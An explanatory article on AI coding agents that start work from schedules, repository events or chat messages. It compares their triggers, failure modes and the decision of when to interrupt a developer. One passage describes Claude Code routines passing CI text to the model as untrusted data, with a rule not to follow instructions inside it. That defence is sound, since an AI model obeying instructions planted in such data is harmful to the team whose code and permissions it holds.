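# AI coding agents that start work on their own, compared with agents that wait for a prompt

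## How an always-on agent differs from a coding session

An AI coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until it finishes a task. Most coding agents work in sessions. A developer asks for something, and the agent does it and then waits for the next request. A newer kind of system stays connected to a team's code, chat and other tools between tasks, and can start work without waiting for a prompt. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a product of this kind in March 2026 and called the agents customers could build with it "always-on agents". These systems differ a good deal in how much they let the model decide, and the terms for them are not yet settled.

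### One bug, handled twice

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects discount codes that customers type in lower case. A support worker reports the problem in the team's chat.

With a session-based agent, a developer has to read that post and decide to deal with it. The developer opens a terminal in the shop's repository, the shared store of the project's code and its change history, and types a request for a fix. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the agent then gathers context, acts and verifies, repeating these steps as needed. For a failing test, that could mean running the tests, reading the error, searching for the files involved, editing them and running the tests again. The developer can stop the run with a key press or type a correction while it is under way.

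Once the fix looks right, the developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. Colleagues comment on it line by line, and a server automatically builds the changed program and runs its tests, a practice called continuous integration (CI). When the required reviews and checks have passed, someone merges the change and the session ends. Unless the developer reopens the old conversation, a later session starts without it, and only notes saved to a file carry over.

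With an always-on agent, the developer may not see a bug report until a fix exists. In *Build agents that run automatically*, Ma (2026) describes how Cursor uses such an agent on its own code. A bug report in a Slack channel starts an agent on a cloud machine. The agent checks whether anyone has already reported the bug, files an issue in the team's tracker, looks for the cause in the code, attempts a fix and replies in the original thread with a summary. It can also open a pull request. According to *Automations*, Cursor's manual for the feature, this ability is on by default for every automation that works in a repository.

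A coding session and an always-on agent differ in what happens before the pull request. In a session, a person reads the complaint, decides that it is worth fixing today, writes the request and can watch the work. An always-on system skips each of these steps, leaves it to the model, or relies on an instruction that someone wrote weeks earlier. From the pull request onward, both can go through the same CI and the same reviewer.

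An always-on agent and a coding session could use the same model. They differ in the harness, the software around the model, which Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. Anthropic says the loop and tools in its own product stay the same whether someone reaches the agent from a terminal, Slack or a CI pipeline. A session's harness takes typed instructions, while an always-on agent's harness also accepts input from other programs, such as the chat service, the code host or a clock. It also needs somewhere to keep information between runs, because no open conversation holds it. Cursor uses a notes file that the agent can read and rewrite each time the same automation runs.

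### Autonomy and proactivity

Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), both at Google Labs, argue in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* for distinguishing autonomy from proactivity. Following a 2023 taxonomy by Händler, they define autonomy as the ability to act without supervision. Proactivity is the ability to decide whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. Press coverage mostly calls always-on agents "more autonomous". The Chinese company DeepSeek also named autonomy as what sets its Super-Agent apart from session tools, according to Asianet Newsable's *Weeks Ahead Of Expected Anthropic IPO, DeepSeek Launches Autonomous Coding Agent*. By Bui and Evangelopoulos's definitions, DeepSeek picked the wrong word, because an agent that spots a bug report in a group chat and submits a fix without being tagged is showing proactivity.

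An agent can be autonomous without being proactive. Claude Code's /goal command, for example, keeps an agent working until it meets a condition. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of raising a homepage's score to 90 in Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, with a limit of five tries. Whenever the agent is about to finish, a second model checks the condition and sends it back to work if the score is still too low. With a bigger goal, such as clearing several hundred failing tests, a run like this could go on unattended for hours. It would be highly autonomous but not proactive, because a person asked for the work and chose when to ask.

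A simple script might run at 2 a.m. every day, count the tests that failed the day before and post the number in the team chat. It runs each night without a prompt, but it has almost no autonomy because it can do only one thing and would fail if the log file moved. It also isn't very proactive by the strict definition, because it decides nothing and posts the number whether or not anyone needs it. A clearer example of proactivity without much autonomy would be an assistant that reads the same results, identifies the one failure that threatens the morning's release and messages the person responsible, but has no permission to change the code.

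So starting unprompted and deciding to start are separate things as well, and a lot of products do only the former.

### Three levels

Bui and Evangelopoulos turn this into a three-level scale, drawing on Horvitz's 1999 principles for interfaces where a person and a program share the initiative. The discount-code bug shows how the levels differ.

A Level 1, or reactive, agent runs only when a developer starts an interaction. It observes what the developer gives it and what it reads during the run, and it decides how to do the task. Between requests it monitors nothing, doesn't track time and holds no candidate actions, so the discount bug can sit in the chat for a month without the agent acting on it. The definition also doesn't include learning from the developer's response when to speak up.

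A Level 2, or scheduled, agent runs at a set time or when a predefined event occurs, and it observes what that trigger delivers. It may filter, batch, rank or summarise the material. Developers can accept, edit or dismiss the result, but their response does not automatically change when the agent next interrupts them. For example, an agent that runs on every message in the support channel will pick up the discount bug, but it will treat the next forty reports the same way until someone edits its instructions, even if the team ignores its replies.

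At Level 3 (situation-aware), the agent observes a continuous stream of events from five sources: code, project management, communication, infrastructure and the developer's own behaviour. It weighs the expected benefit of a message against its interruption cost, meaning the time and concentration the developer would lose by receiving it at that moment. Then it notifies the developer, asks a question, drafts a change or decides to stay silent. It learns a model of the individual developer, which it updates after each acceptance, dismissal or delay. It might hold back a fix for the discount bug while the one person who knows the checkout code is dealing with an outage, and offer it an hour later.

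Bui and Evangelopoulos's position paper reports no measured results. Level 3 is a design target, and they put every deployed product in their survey at Level 1 or Level 2. Their scale is useful mainly because it separates observing, deciding and learning. It is less useful for sorting real products, since a product can do one of these without the others. In September 2026, after the paper came out, Cursor released a feature that Lindh, in *Introducing Projects*, describes as a coordinator agent that can watch a Slack channel or follow all of a developer's pull requests, and that learns the developer's preferences with each turn of feedback. This covers part of Level 3. But Lindh doesn't mention the agent estimating whether it is a good moment to interrupt, which is the part Bui and Evangelopoulos care about most.

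Level 2 is also very wide, so two systems at this level may leave very different amounts of judgment to the model. It includes both the two-in-the-morning script and an agent that reads every message in a channel and decides which ones describe a bug. An agent at this level can also choose to do nothing, but only under rules that a person wrote and that stay fixed until a person changes them. Cursor, for example, advises people who set up an automation to state in the prompt when the agent should open a pull request, comment or do nothing.

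### Who chose the moment, the task and the method

A person sets up these agents. In Cursor's product, they pick a trigger, write a prompt, choose the tools and the repository, and turn the automation on. One could fairly object that an agent following such instructions initiates nothing, and that "self-initiated" is too generous a term for event-driven software.

Jonas Nelle, Cursor's engineering chief for asynchronous agents, told TechCrunch that "anything that an automation kicks off, a human could have also kicked off", according to The Hans India's *Cursor launches ‘Automations’ to let AI coding agents run tasks independently*. He is right in the sense that an always-on agent has no capability that a prompted one lacks. But Nelle added that starting agents automatically changes which tasks models can usefully do in a codebase. Cursor reports running hundreds of automations an hour, more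 than anyone would start by hand.

A developer who starts a run has normally looked at the bug that prompted it and decided that it is worth the effort that day. When an automation starts the run, the person who set it up approved a category of events in advance and has probably not seen the specific event that triggered it.

An always-on agent differs from a coding session in who chooses when to work and what to work on. The model already chooses the method in a coding session, since a developer who types "fix the failing tests" doesn't dictate which files to open. Anthropic similarly sorts agent loops by what the developer hands over. In a turn-by-turn exchange, the developer can hand over the checking of the work. With /goal, the developer hands over the decision to stop, and with a timed loop, the trigger. In what Anthropic calls a proactive loop, the developer hands over the prompt itself,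 so an event or a schedule supplies each piece of work with no human there in real time.

A cron job is the simplest case (cron is the standard scheduler on Unix computers, which runs a given command at given times). If the command is a plain script, a person chose the hour, the task and every step. If the command launches an agent, a person still chose the hour, but the model makes some of the decisions about the task and the steps. Ma describes an agent at Cursor that reviews recently merged code every morning, identifies areas that need tests, writes the tests, runs them and opens a pull request. A person set the hour and the general aim, but the model partly chooses the task because it picks which areas to work on.

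A CI repair agent starts from a failure. In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer uses a command to have Claude Code check their pull request every five minutes, address review comments and fix failing CI. The developer chooses the pull request and the kind of work, but the specific repair and its timing depend on what breaks and when. The model decides how to fix the failure but has little choice of task, because the CI system reports which check failed and everyone can see the result.

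An agent that watches a chat channel has to work out its task from the messages. A support worker who posts "the discount box is doing that thing again" can set the agent to work, possibly without knowing that it reads the channel. The agent has only a rule written earlier, such as "handle bug reports posted here", so the model must decide whether the post is a bug report, whether the bug is new, which part of the code it concerns, and whether it is worth fixing. In another example from Anthropic, an agent checks a feedback channel every hour and must keep working until it has triaged, acted on and answered every report it found. Whether it has any work to do, and what that work is, still depends on how the model interprets the messages.

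| | Moment | Task | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted session | The developer | The developer | Mostly the model |
| Cron job that runs a script | A person, in advance | A person, in advance | A person, in advance |
| CI repair agent | Whoever's change breaks the build | A person sets the kind of work; the failed check supplies the instance | The model |
| Chat-watching agent | Whoever posts the message | The model, within a written rule | The model |

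The objection is partly right, because in all of these cases the agent acts on a rule that traces back to a person. It is still useful to call a run self-initiated when nobody asked for that piece of work, even though a person may have written the rule that allows it. How much initiative the agent has then depends largely on how broad the rule is. "Fix failing CI on my pull request" leaves it little to decide, while "Maintain code quality" leaves it nearly everything.

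Some arrangements move along this range while they run. Lindh describes migrations, which replace one framework or styling system with another across a whole codebase. The developer and the coordinator agent first agree on a safe approach. The coordinator then keeps working by itself, and the developer reviews the early pull requests closely and later ones less as the fixes hold up. A person chose the task and helped choose the method, but the agent decides when to make each further change. One Cursor engineer's project goes further. Its coordinator scans every new pull request for components that belong in the company's shared design system, and when it finds the same mistake twice, it adds a lint rule, an automatic check that flags the pattern in later code. These rules are small standing instructions written by an agent that itself began under a person's standing instruction. This is the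 vendor's account of its own product, so it is evidence that the arrangement exists but weak evidence of how well it works.

### Fixed rules and judgment

Dependency updaters such as GitHub's Dependabot were opening unrequested pull requests years before language-model agents did. They check for newer versions of a project's dependencies, the outside code it relies on. When they find one, they change the version number in the project's files and propose the change. If an agent counts as self-initiated when nobody asked for the particular piece of work, these updaters qualify as much as any Cursor product does.

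The updater acts on a fully specified condition, whether a newer version exists, so someone who knows the configuration and the list of released versions can work out in advance which pull requests will appear. If the rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way every time, and one edit fixes it. A language model works from conditions that are less fully specified. Ma describes an automation at Cursor that classifies each pull request by risk, based on how much a mistake could affect, how complex the change is and what it does to infrastructure. It approves low-risk pull requests automatically and assigns up to two reviewers to the others. The model judges what counts as low risk for each change, without a formula, and Cursor logs the decisions so that people can audit them and adjust the instructions.

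This kind of judgment lets an agent use a message such as "doing that thing again", which a keyword rule for "bug" or "error" would miss. It also makes the agent less predictable. The agent may treat two similar messages differently, and a developer cannot tell for certain from the instructions how it will treat each one. Running a script is also cheaper than having a model reason through the steps, so Anthropic advises using scripts for deterministic work.

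Systems often combine fixed filters with the model's judgment. A Cursor automation can filter Slack messages by keyword before any agent starts, or run only when someone adds a particular label to an issue, so the model judges only what gets through. A team can gauge how much initiative it has given the agent by checking what the filter lets through. If the support channel has no filter, every top-level message there starts a run, and the prompt has to specify which messages the model should ignore.

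## What starts the agent: schedules, repository events and messages

An always-on agent isn't running for most of the day. Between tasks, there is usually only a saved configuration and a service that waits for a trigger matching it. The trigger the team chooses therefore limits what the agent can find out about and how soon, and largely determines how much the agent costs to run.

### From a failed build to a repair

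Suppose a CI test fails on a pull request that makes the shop accept discount codes in lower case. Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* gives an example that fits this case. A routine stores a prompt for Claude Code and lists the repositories the agent should work in and the other services it may use. Anthropic has begun to rename routines "scheduled tasks", but the older name is less confusing because a routine doesn't need a schedule.

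The team adds one step to its CI workflow that runs only after a failure, so a passing build never reaches the agent. This filter doesn't use a model. When a test fails, the step sends a webhook, an automatic web request from one program to another, to an address that belongs to one routine. The request carries a secret token and a line of text with the workflow's name, the run number and the branch.

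Anthropic's server checks the token, creates a session and replies with a link to it. The CI job doesn't wait for the agent to finish. The session then clones (copies) the repository onto a cloud machine. The team can easily overlook that a run started this way begins on the repository's default branch unless the prompt names another. The default branch doesn't contain the discount-code change, so without an instruction to switch branches, the agent will look for the failure in code that passes its tests. GitHub's own pull request events avoid this problem because Anthropic normally starts those runs from the pull request's latest commit.

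The agent receives the saved prompt as its assignment. The line from CI arrives separately, in a block marked as untrusted data, with a instruction not to follow any instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says to. The saved prompt therefore has to refer to the block explicitly, for example by asking the agent to investigate the failure it describes, or the agent will treat the failure report as background.

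If the repair works, the agent pushes it to a new branch whose name starts with "claude/", and the repair can go into a pull request from there. The routine's history lists the run as succeeded, but that only means the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. A run that fixed nothing because the network blocked a download can get the same label, so someone has to open the transcript to find out whether anything was fixed.

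GitHub has moved the whole sequence inside its CI service, Actions, so no outside service has to be notified. With Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, a developer writes instructions in a text file and GitHub compiles it into an ordinary Actions workflow. Settings at the top of the file list the permissions and triggers. According to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, the triggers can be standard Actions events such as a push, an issue or a schedule. Each run appears in the usual job logs and is subject to the usual spending limits. Teams can choose the agent that does the work, including Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini.

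### Clock schedules

A schedule suits problems that don't trigger an event, such as documentation that no longer matches the code. Anthropic suggests a weekly routine that scans recently merged pull requests, flags documentation that mentions the changed interfaces and proposes updates. In September, GitHub (2026) described a daily agent called jsweep, which cleans one file a day in a folder of old JavaScript helpers, starting with those that have type checking switched off. Cleaning the whole folder this way will take a long time, but nobody has to review a huge change.

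Google used schedules more heavily with its coding agent, Jules. *New updates make Jules a proactive AI partner* describes how the team behind Google's design tool Stitch runs a "pod" of Jules agents every day, each with one role such as performance, security or test coverage. Google says this made Jules one of the largest contributors to the Stitch repository. But Google is describing its own product, and the volume of contributions doesn't show how useful they were.

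A scheduled agent misses anything that appears and disappears between two runs, and it detects everything else late. Cursor also warns that a scheduled run may start late, though never early. Anthropic says a run set for exactly 9:00 can start several minutes late and advises picking a time such as 9:07. Anthropic's form takes preset times in the user's local time zone but reads a plain cron expression in UTC, so a developer in New York who replaces a 9 a.m. preset with a custom expression for hour 9 will get the run at 4 or 5 a.m.

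A scheduled agent has to start and look for work even when there is nothing to do. Jules's Suggested Tasks feature limits this waste by separating the search from the repair. According to Google's *Suggested Tasks*, Jules periodically scans up to five repositories, without being prompted, for TODO comments, the notes that developers leave in code about unfinished work. It shows a proposed fix for each one it judges resolvable, but does not start on it until the developer clicks a button.

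TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* reports that Google is winding down Jules in favour of another product, Antigravity, and that users have until 11 November 2027 to finish their sessions before existing projects become read-only.

### Repository events

A repository trigger starts an agent when the code host sends notice of a change. Cursor can start an agent when someone opens, updates or merges a pull request, leaves a comment, changes a label or resolves a review thread, or when a CI check finishes. It supports all of these triggers on GitHub but fewer on GitLab and Bitbucket.

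These triggers react sooner than a schedule, but only to events that the product supports, and triggers with similar names can behave differently. Cursor's "workflow run completed" trigger fires for CI runs that began with a push, but not for those that began with a pull request. A team that wants to catch failing pull requests needs "CI completed" instead. Cursor also doesn't run most pull request triggers on changes from forks (separate copies of a repository, which outsiders commonly use to contribute), because running outside code with the repository's permissions isn't safe.

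Filters can also cause an agent to miss events without warning. Claude Code routines can filter pull requests by author, title, description, branch, label and state, and Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* notes that every condition must match. A pattern filter tests the whole field, so the pattern "hotfix" matches a pull request titled exactly "hotfix" but not one titled "hotfix for discount codes".

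Event triggers cost more when the team is more active. Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, runs when someone opens or updates a pull request, which Ma says happens thousands of times a day. Cursor bills each automation run at the API price of the chosen model. The choice of event can also affect how long an agent can work. Ma describes a security reviewer that runs on each push to the main branch, after the pull request stage, so that it can take longer without delaying anyone. But a vulnerability may already be in the shared code when the agent finds it.

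### Messages and alerts

Messages alert agents to problems that don't show up in the repository. Besides Slack, Cursor can respond to Linear (an issue tracker), Sentry (which collects software errors) and PagerDuty (which calls engineers when a service breaks). In one of Ma's examples, a PagerDuty incident starts an agent that reads the logs and looks for recent code changes. The agent then sends the on-call engineers the alert and a pull request with a proposed fix. Ma says this has significantly reduced Cursor's response time, but gives no figures.

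An alert works only if someone has defined what counts as abnormal. The discount-code bug would probably never set one off, because the checkout page is supposed to reject some codes. A support worker's message about the bug can start a run, but only if it is posted in the right place. Cursor's Slack triggers work only in public channels, and without a message filter they ignore replies inside a thread, so a colleague's reply of "same with gift cards" wouldn't start a run.

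Some message triggers are effectively prompts, because a person has looked at a particular piece of work and asked for it to be done. In Cursor, for example, a developer can read a bug report in Slack and start an agent by reacting with an emoji. Similarly, Anthropic gives the example of a routine that copies a fix to another branch only when a maintainer adds a "needs-backport" label. Neither run is self-initiated in any useful sense, although both use the same mechanisms as self-initiated runs.

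Alerts tend to arrive in bursts, so rate limits matter more for them than for other triggers. Anthropic accepts up to 30 starts an hour for each routine and 100 API starts an hour for each account. If an outage produced 200 alerts in an hour and each one called the same routine, at least 170 calls would fail. Those failures may not matter much, since most of the alerts would have the same cause, but the first 30 agents would still be investigating the same outage. It would be better for the monitoring tool to group the alerts and send one request.

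### A process that stays awake

A program that stays open on a developer's computer can also start an agent at intervals. In Claude Code, the desktop app runs local tasks this way, and the /loop command repeats a check within an open session. A local task can read files that the developer hasn't yet shared, which a cloud agent can't. A loop can also use the earlier conversation in its session. But as Anthropic notes, local tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake, so the agent misses whatever happens while a laptop is closed.

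Claude Code source code that leaked in March 2026 contained an unreleased mode called KAIROS. Leaked code is weak evidence about a product, because companies later change or abandon many of the features they write. Anthropic's comparison of scheduling options in Claude Code lists cloud tasks, desktop tasks and /loop, but not KAIROS.

Polling means waking the agent at regular intervals to check for changes, and it gets expensive when each check runs a model. An agent that checks one pull request every 10 minutes makes 144 checks a day. If the pull request changes five times that day, at least 139 of those checks find nothing new, whereas a webhook would start only five runs. Polling also detects each change about five minutes late on average. Checking hourly instead cuts the number of checks to 24 a day but raises the average delay to half an hour.

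A webhook isn't always cheaper than polling. If reviewers leave 200 comments on a busy day, an unfiltered comment trigger starts 200 runs, while a polling agent makes 144 checks and can handle several comments at once. Teams can also avoid most of polling's cost by using a plain script to compare the latest commit and comment with those from its previous check, and start the agent only if they differ. On a day with five changes, that means 144 nearly free checks and at most five model runs.

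ChatGPT's monitoring tasks poll the web and connected apps for changes and notify the user only when there is something to report. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*, reports that these tasks run at most once an hour and don't support webhooks. Replit, an online coding platform, also limits its recurring tasks to at most once an hour.

| Product | What can start a run | Limits or billing | Status |
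|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Automations | Schedule, code host, Slack, Linear, Sentry, PagerDuty, webhook | Billed by usage | Launched March 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code routines | Schedule, API request, GitHub event | Schedules hourly at most; 30 API starts an hour per routine, 100 per account | Research preview |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Actions events, including schedules | Actions spending limits | Public preview |
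| Google's Jules | Schedule; periodic scan for suggestions | Suggestions on five repositories | Winding down |
| Replit Routines | Schedule | Hourly at most; 5 active on Core plans, 10 on Pro | Available on paid plans |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Schedule, including monitoring | Hourly at most; 3 to 15 active, depending on plan | Available |

These numbers change quickly. Anthropic used to limit how many routine runs an account could start each day, but now sets a separate hourly limit for each way of starting a run.

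### Duplicate runs and missed events

The CI step from the earlier example might send its request and lose the connection before the reply arrives. Without the reply, it has no record of whether the agent started, so it sends the request again. Anthropic warns that every successful request creates a new session, so two agents may be repairing the same test and may each open a pull request.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request and repeats when it retries, so that the server can recognise the second copy. Plane's *Create a routine run* says that callers of that company's service, which is similar to Anthropic's, should send such a key with every retry. Anthropic's interface doesn't have one, so the team can instead keep its own list of CI failures that it has already sent to the agent. Asking the agent to look for an existing pull request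 first is less reliable, because two agents that start together may both look before either has opened one.

A key doesn't help when the two events are different. If a developer pushes twice within a minute, a Claude Code routine that reacts to updates starts two independent sessions. The remedy is a rule for overlapping runs. Replit makes a routine wait if other work is in progress and doesn't add a second pending run for the same routine. Paperclip's *Routines*, the manual for a system that assigns recurring work to agents, lists a concurrency policy as part of every routine.

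Missed events are hard to notice because there is no run to show that anything went wrong. Anthropic drops GitHub events that exceed its hourly caps. If a user's GitHub connection expires, the routine skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns itself off. API requests fail more visibly. A caller who exceeds the limit gets an error with a retry time, and can safely try again then because no session has started.

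A scheduled sweep covers most of these gaps. Anthropic gives the example of a review routine that responds to each new pull request and also runs every night. The nightly run has to check whether each open pull request has been reviewed, because a run that only repeats the last event would miss the same things again. Paperclip has a catch-up policy for missed scheduled runs. A team choosing such a policy should consider whether five missed daily summaries need five runs or just one.

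### Stale state

The information in a trigger can be out of date by the time the agent finishes. Suppose a check fails at 10:00, the agent starts work on that commit at 10:01, and the developer pushes a fix at 10:04. At 10:15 the agent proposes a repair for a problem that no longer exists, and a reviewer has to work out why there are two fixes. Late starts and queues lengthen the time between the trigger and the proposal.

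Cloning the repository afresh for each run, as Claude Code does, prevents the agent from starting with an outdated copy of the code, but the clone won't include changes that arrive during the run. It is safer to treat the event only as a reason to check the repository's current state. The event notice should include the commit it refers to, and the agent should compare this with the branch's latest commit before it starts and again before it pushes. If the commits differ, the agent should check whether the failure still exists.

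Notes that an agent keeps between runs can become outdated too. An agent that recorded "the payment tests fail at random, ignore them" may keep ignoring them after someone has fixed the randomness and the failures are real. Cursor lets agents delete outdated notes during a run and lets people edit them, but someone or something still has to notice that a note is outdated.

### An agent that triggers itself

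An agent that responds to new commits and also makes commits can start itself again. This could happen in the earlier example of a CI step that calls a routine after every failure. The agent pushes an attempted repair to a new branch, CI runs on that branch, the test fails again, and the step calls the routine. If each round takes ten minutes, the loop makes six runs an hour, which is too few to reach Anthropic's limit of 30 an hour. By the next morning, the team could have paid for dozens of attempts to fix the same failure.

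The simplest remedy is to make the trigger ignore the agent's own work, but filtering by author name doesn't work for Claude Code routines. Their commits and pull requests carry the GitHub identity of the user who created the routine, so a filter that excludes the agent also excludes that developer. A Cursor automation that runs as a service account opens pull requests under the name "cursor", so a filter can tell them apart from a person's.

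Branch names are more reliable in Claude Code, where the agent's branches start with "claude/" by default. In the CI example, the team can add a condition that skips those branches. Routines triggered directly by GitHub events are harder to filter, because the filter has a "starts with" operator but no simple "does not start with" operator. For these routines, the team can accept only the branch names that its developers use, or require a label that a person adds. Branch filters also stop working if the agent pushes to the developer's own branch. The agent then needs to mark its commits and check for that mark before doing anything else.

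A trigger that ignores all of the agent's commits won't start the agent again if its first repair fails. The team could instead limit the number of attempts, for example by letting the agent try to fix a given failure twice before leaving it to a person. Because every run starts a new session, the count has to be stored outside the session, for instance in a label on the pull request.

Two agents can also trigger each other repeatedly, even when neither responds to its own work. One reviews each update to a pull request and leaves comments, and the other reads the comments and pushes fixes, which gives the first a new update to review. The team may want this, and the loop ends when the reviewer has no more objections, but it continues if the reviewer can always find another small improvement. Cursor lets a team set Bugbot to run only once per pull request, which breaks the loop but means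 Bugbot doesn't review later commits, including the second agent's fixes.

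## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

An agent started by a trigger often has to work out whether anyone wants help with the problem, and whether helping is worth an interruption. A prompted agent may need to ask what the developer meant, but the request shows that the developer wants the work done and is ready to talk about it.

### A calendar assistant from 1999

Research on this decision began long before coding agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. The software should estimate what the user wants, weigh the likely benefits and harms of acting on that estimate, and consider the user's attention when deciding when to act. It can ask when it is unsure, but it should take into account that needless questions bother the user. Other principles limit the harm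 from a wrong guess. Users should be able to start or dismiss the service easily, and the software should do less when it is unsure, so that the user has less to undo.

Horvitz's example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment. If it couldn't identify a particular day, it showed a whole week or month instead of guessing.

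Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. The software either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants it to or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility u, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. The two choices then have these expected utilities:

- **Acting:** p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- **Not acting:** p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

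Acting is the better choice once p passes the threshold Horvitz calls p*, where acting and not acting have equal expected utility. If the user is concentrating on something else, p* rises because an unwanted calendar window does more harm. If the user is in a hurry and would lose more by going without help, p* falls.

Horvitz also measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help.

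### Benefit minus interruption cost

Bui and Evangelopoulos adapt this reasoning to coding agents. At each decision point, a Level 3 agent should choose whichever of its four actions (notify, question, draft or stay silent) has the highest expected benefit after subtracting the interruption cost:

a* = argmax over a in A of ( E[U(o; θ)] − Cost(sₜ, a; θ) )

"Argmax" means the action that gives the largest value. The other symbols are easier to follow with the discount-code bug as an example.

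| Symbol | Meaning | Discount-code example |
|---|---|---|
| t | The moment of the decision | Just after the support worker's message |
| A, a, a* | The set of actions, any one of them, and the best one | Notify, question, draft, stay silent |
| sₜ | The developer's state at that moment | Editing unrelated code, with a meeting in ten minutes |
| ℰₜ | Events from all sources since the last decision | The message, and a recent commit to the checkout page |
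| o | What the developer sees happen as a result of the action | They receive a fix and merge it, or dismiss the message |
| θ | What the agent has learned about this developer | They usually ignore messages before meetings |
| U(o; θ) | How useful that outcome is to this developer | Minutes saved |
| E[...] | The average over possible outcomes, weighted by p(o ∣ a, sₜ, ℰₜ), the probability of each outcome given the action, state and events | Average minutes saved |
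| Cost(sₜ, a; θ) | The cost of breaking the developer's concentration with this action | Minutes lost |

Suppose an agent finds a warning that has a 0.6 probability of being real. Flagging it saves the developer 40 minutes if it is real and nothing if it isn't, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 40 = 24 minutes. If the developer is between tasks and an interruption would take 12 minutes of their time, the expected net gain is 12 minutes and the agent should notify them. If the developer is tracing the cause of an outage and an interruption would take 30 minutes, the expected net loss is 6 minutes, so the agent should stay silent even though the warning is just as likely to be real.

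More generally, if a correct warning saves the developer B minutes and any interruption loses them C minutes, notifying is worthwhile when p × B is greater than C, where p is the probability that the warning is correct. The threshold probability is therefore C/B. In the example, it is 12/40, or 0.3, when the developer is between tasks, and 30/40, or 0.75, during the outage. If an interruption lost the developer more than 40 minutes, even a warning that was certain to be correct wouldn't be worth sending. This rule is a special case of Horvitz's p*, in which silence has a utility of zero, a correct warning B − C and an incorrect one −C.

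The calculation is easy, but the agent has to estimate every number in it. Experiments have measured some effects of interrupting developers, but not how disruptive an interruption would be for a particular developer at a particular moment. Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest estimating this from signs such as whether the code editor is in use, how quickly the developer is typing, whether tests or an incident are in progress, what is on the calendar and which messages the developer has recently dismissed.

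An agent that stays silent now can also notify the developer later. Suppose a warning would save the developer 24 minutes of work, but the interruption would take up 20 minutes now or 12 in an hour, when the developer finishes a task. Notifying now saves a net 4 minutes, while waiting saves 12, provided the warning is still as useful by then. An agent that gives silence a value of zero will interrupt immediately. It will wait only if it includes the chance to notify later in the value of silence.

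Bui and Evangelopoulos give an example in which the right action changes over time. A payment provider announces that it will retire an old version of its interface in two weeks. At first, only a release note mentions the retirement, no tests fail and the developer is dealing with an unrelated incident, so the agent should stay silent. Later, the developer's branch touches the checkout code, CI shows warnings about the old version and a chat thread confirms that the team will migrate this week, so the agent should notify the developer. If the developer then asks it to handle routine migration work, drafting a change may then be right.

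### When asking is better than acting

Horvitz treated asking as a separate option because asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want help, but also helps less when they do. The agent therefore has one threshold for asking instead of staying silent, and a higher one for acting instead of asking.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent could open a pull request for the discount-code bug. If the developer wants the fix, the pull request saves them 40 minutes, after subtracting the time lost to the interruption. If they don't, because the codes are meant to be case-sensitive, they lose 30 minutes reviewing it. If the agent asks first, the developer saves only 30 minutes when they want the fix, because they have to reply and wait, but loses only 5 when they don't. If the probability that they want it is 0.6, the expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = 12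 minutes from the pull request and 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 minutes from the question, so the agent should ask. With these numbers, it should stay silent below a probability of about 0.14, ask between 0.14 and 0.71, and open the pull request above 0.71.

The effort a question takes from the user also depends on what the agent asks. A person may need to say whether discount codes are meant to be case-sensitive, but the agent can find out which file checks the codes by searching the repository. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference in a measure of user attention. Each question counts as one unit, and a language model adds up to one more if the question is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided asking it. When human annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they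 agreed with this measure 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then capped agents built on eight models at one to three questions per customer-service task. This cut the demand on customers' attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the task score they had earned with unlimited questions. The customers were simulated and none of the tasks involved code, so the percentages may not carry over to developers. But the results suggest that agents ask many unnecessary questions.

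### Most events need no response

Even an accurate filter can produce many false alarms if few events need a response. Suppose a support channel receives 300 messages, 20 of which are requests for work, and a filter catches 95% of the requests but wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. It flags 19 requests and 14 other messages, so only 58% of the flagged messages are requests.

These numbers are also invented, but they show that a team can't work out from an error rate alone how often an agent will be wrong when it speaks. If half of the messages were requests, the same filter would be right on about 95% of those it flagged. LookOut's classifier originally learned from 500 emails about scheduling and 500 about other things. Learning from an even mix can make a classifier's probabilities too high for an ordinary inbox, unless something corrects for the difference.

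In *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a coding agent should step in. Three team members labelled each of 1,459 events from the histories of four GitHub repositories, using only what had happened up to that point. They decided that an agent should step in at 174 of the events, or about 12%. In one of these, a user commented with a way to trigger an app crash that the original reporter hadn't been able to reproduce. The comment made an old, unresolved bug testable, though it might look routine by itself.

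Li and colleagues' system, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, caught 90% of these opportunities and stepped in at 18% of the other events. Because the other events were much more common, about 60% of its interventions were unwarranted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, it stepped in at only 12% of the other events, but judging by the reported scores, around half of its interventions were still unwarranted. A different memory system, Mem0, stepped in at just 5% of the other events, the same rate as the hypothetical filter above, but it caught only 26% of the opportunities.

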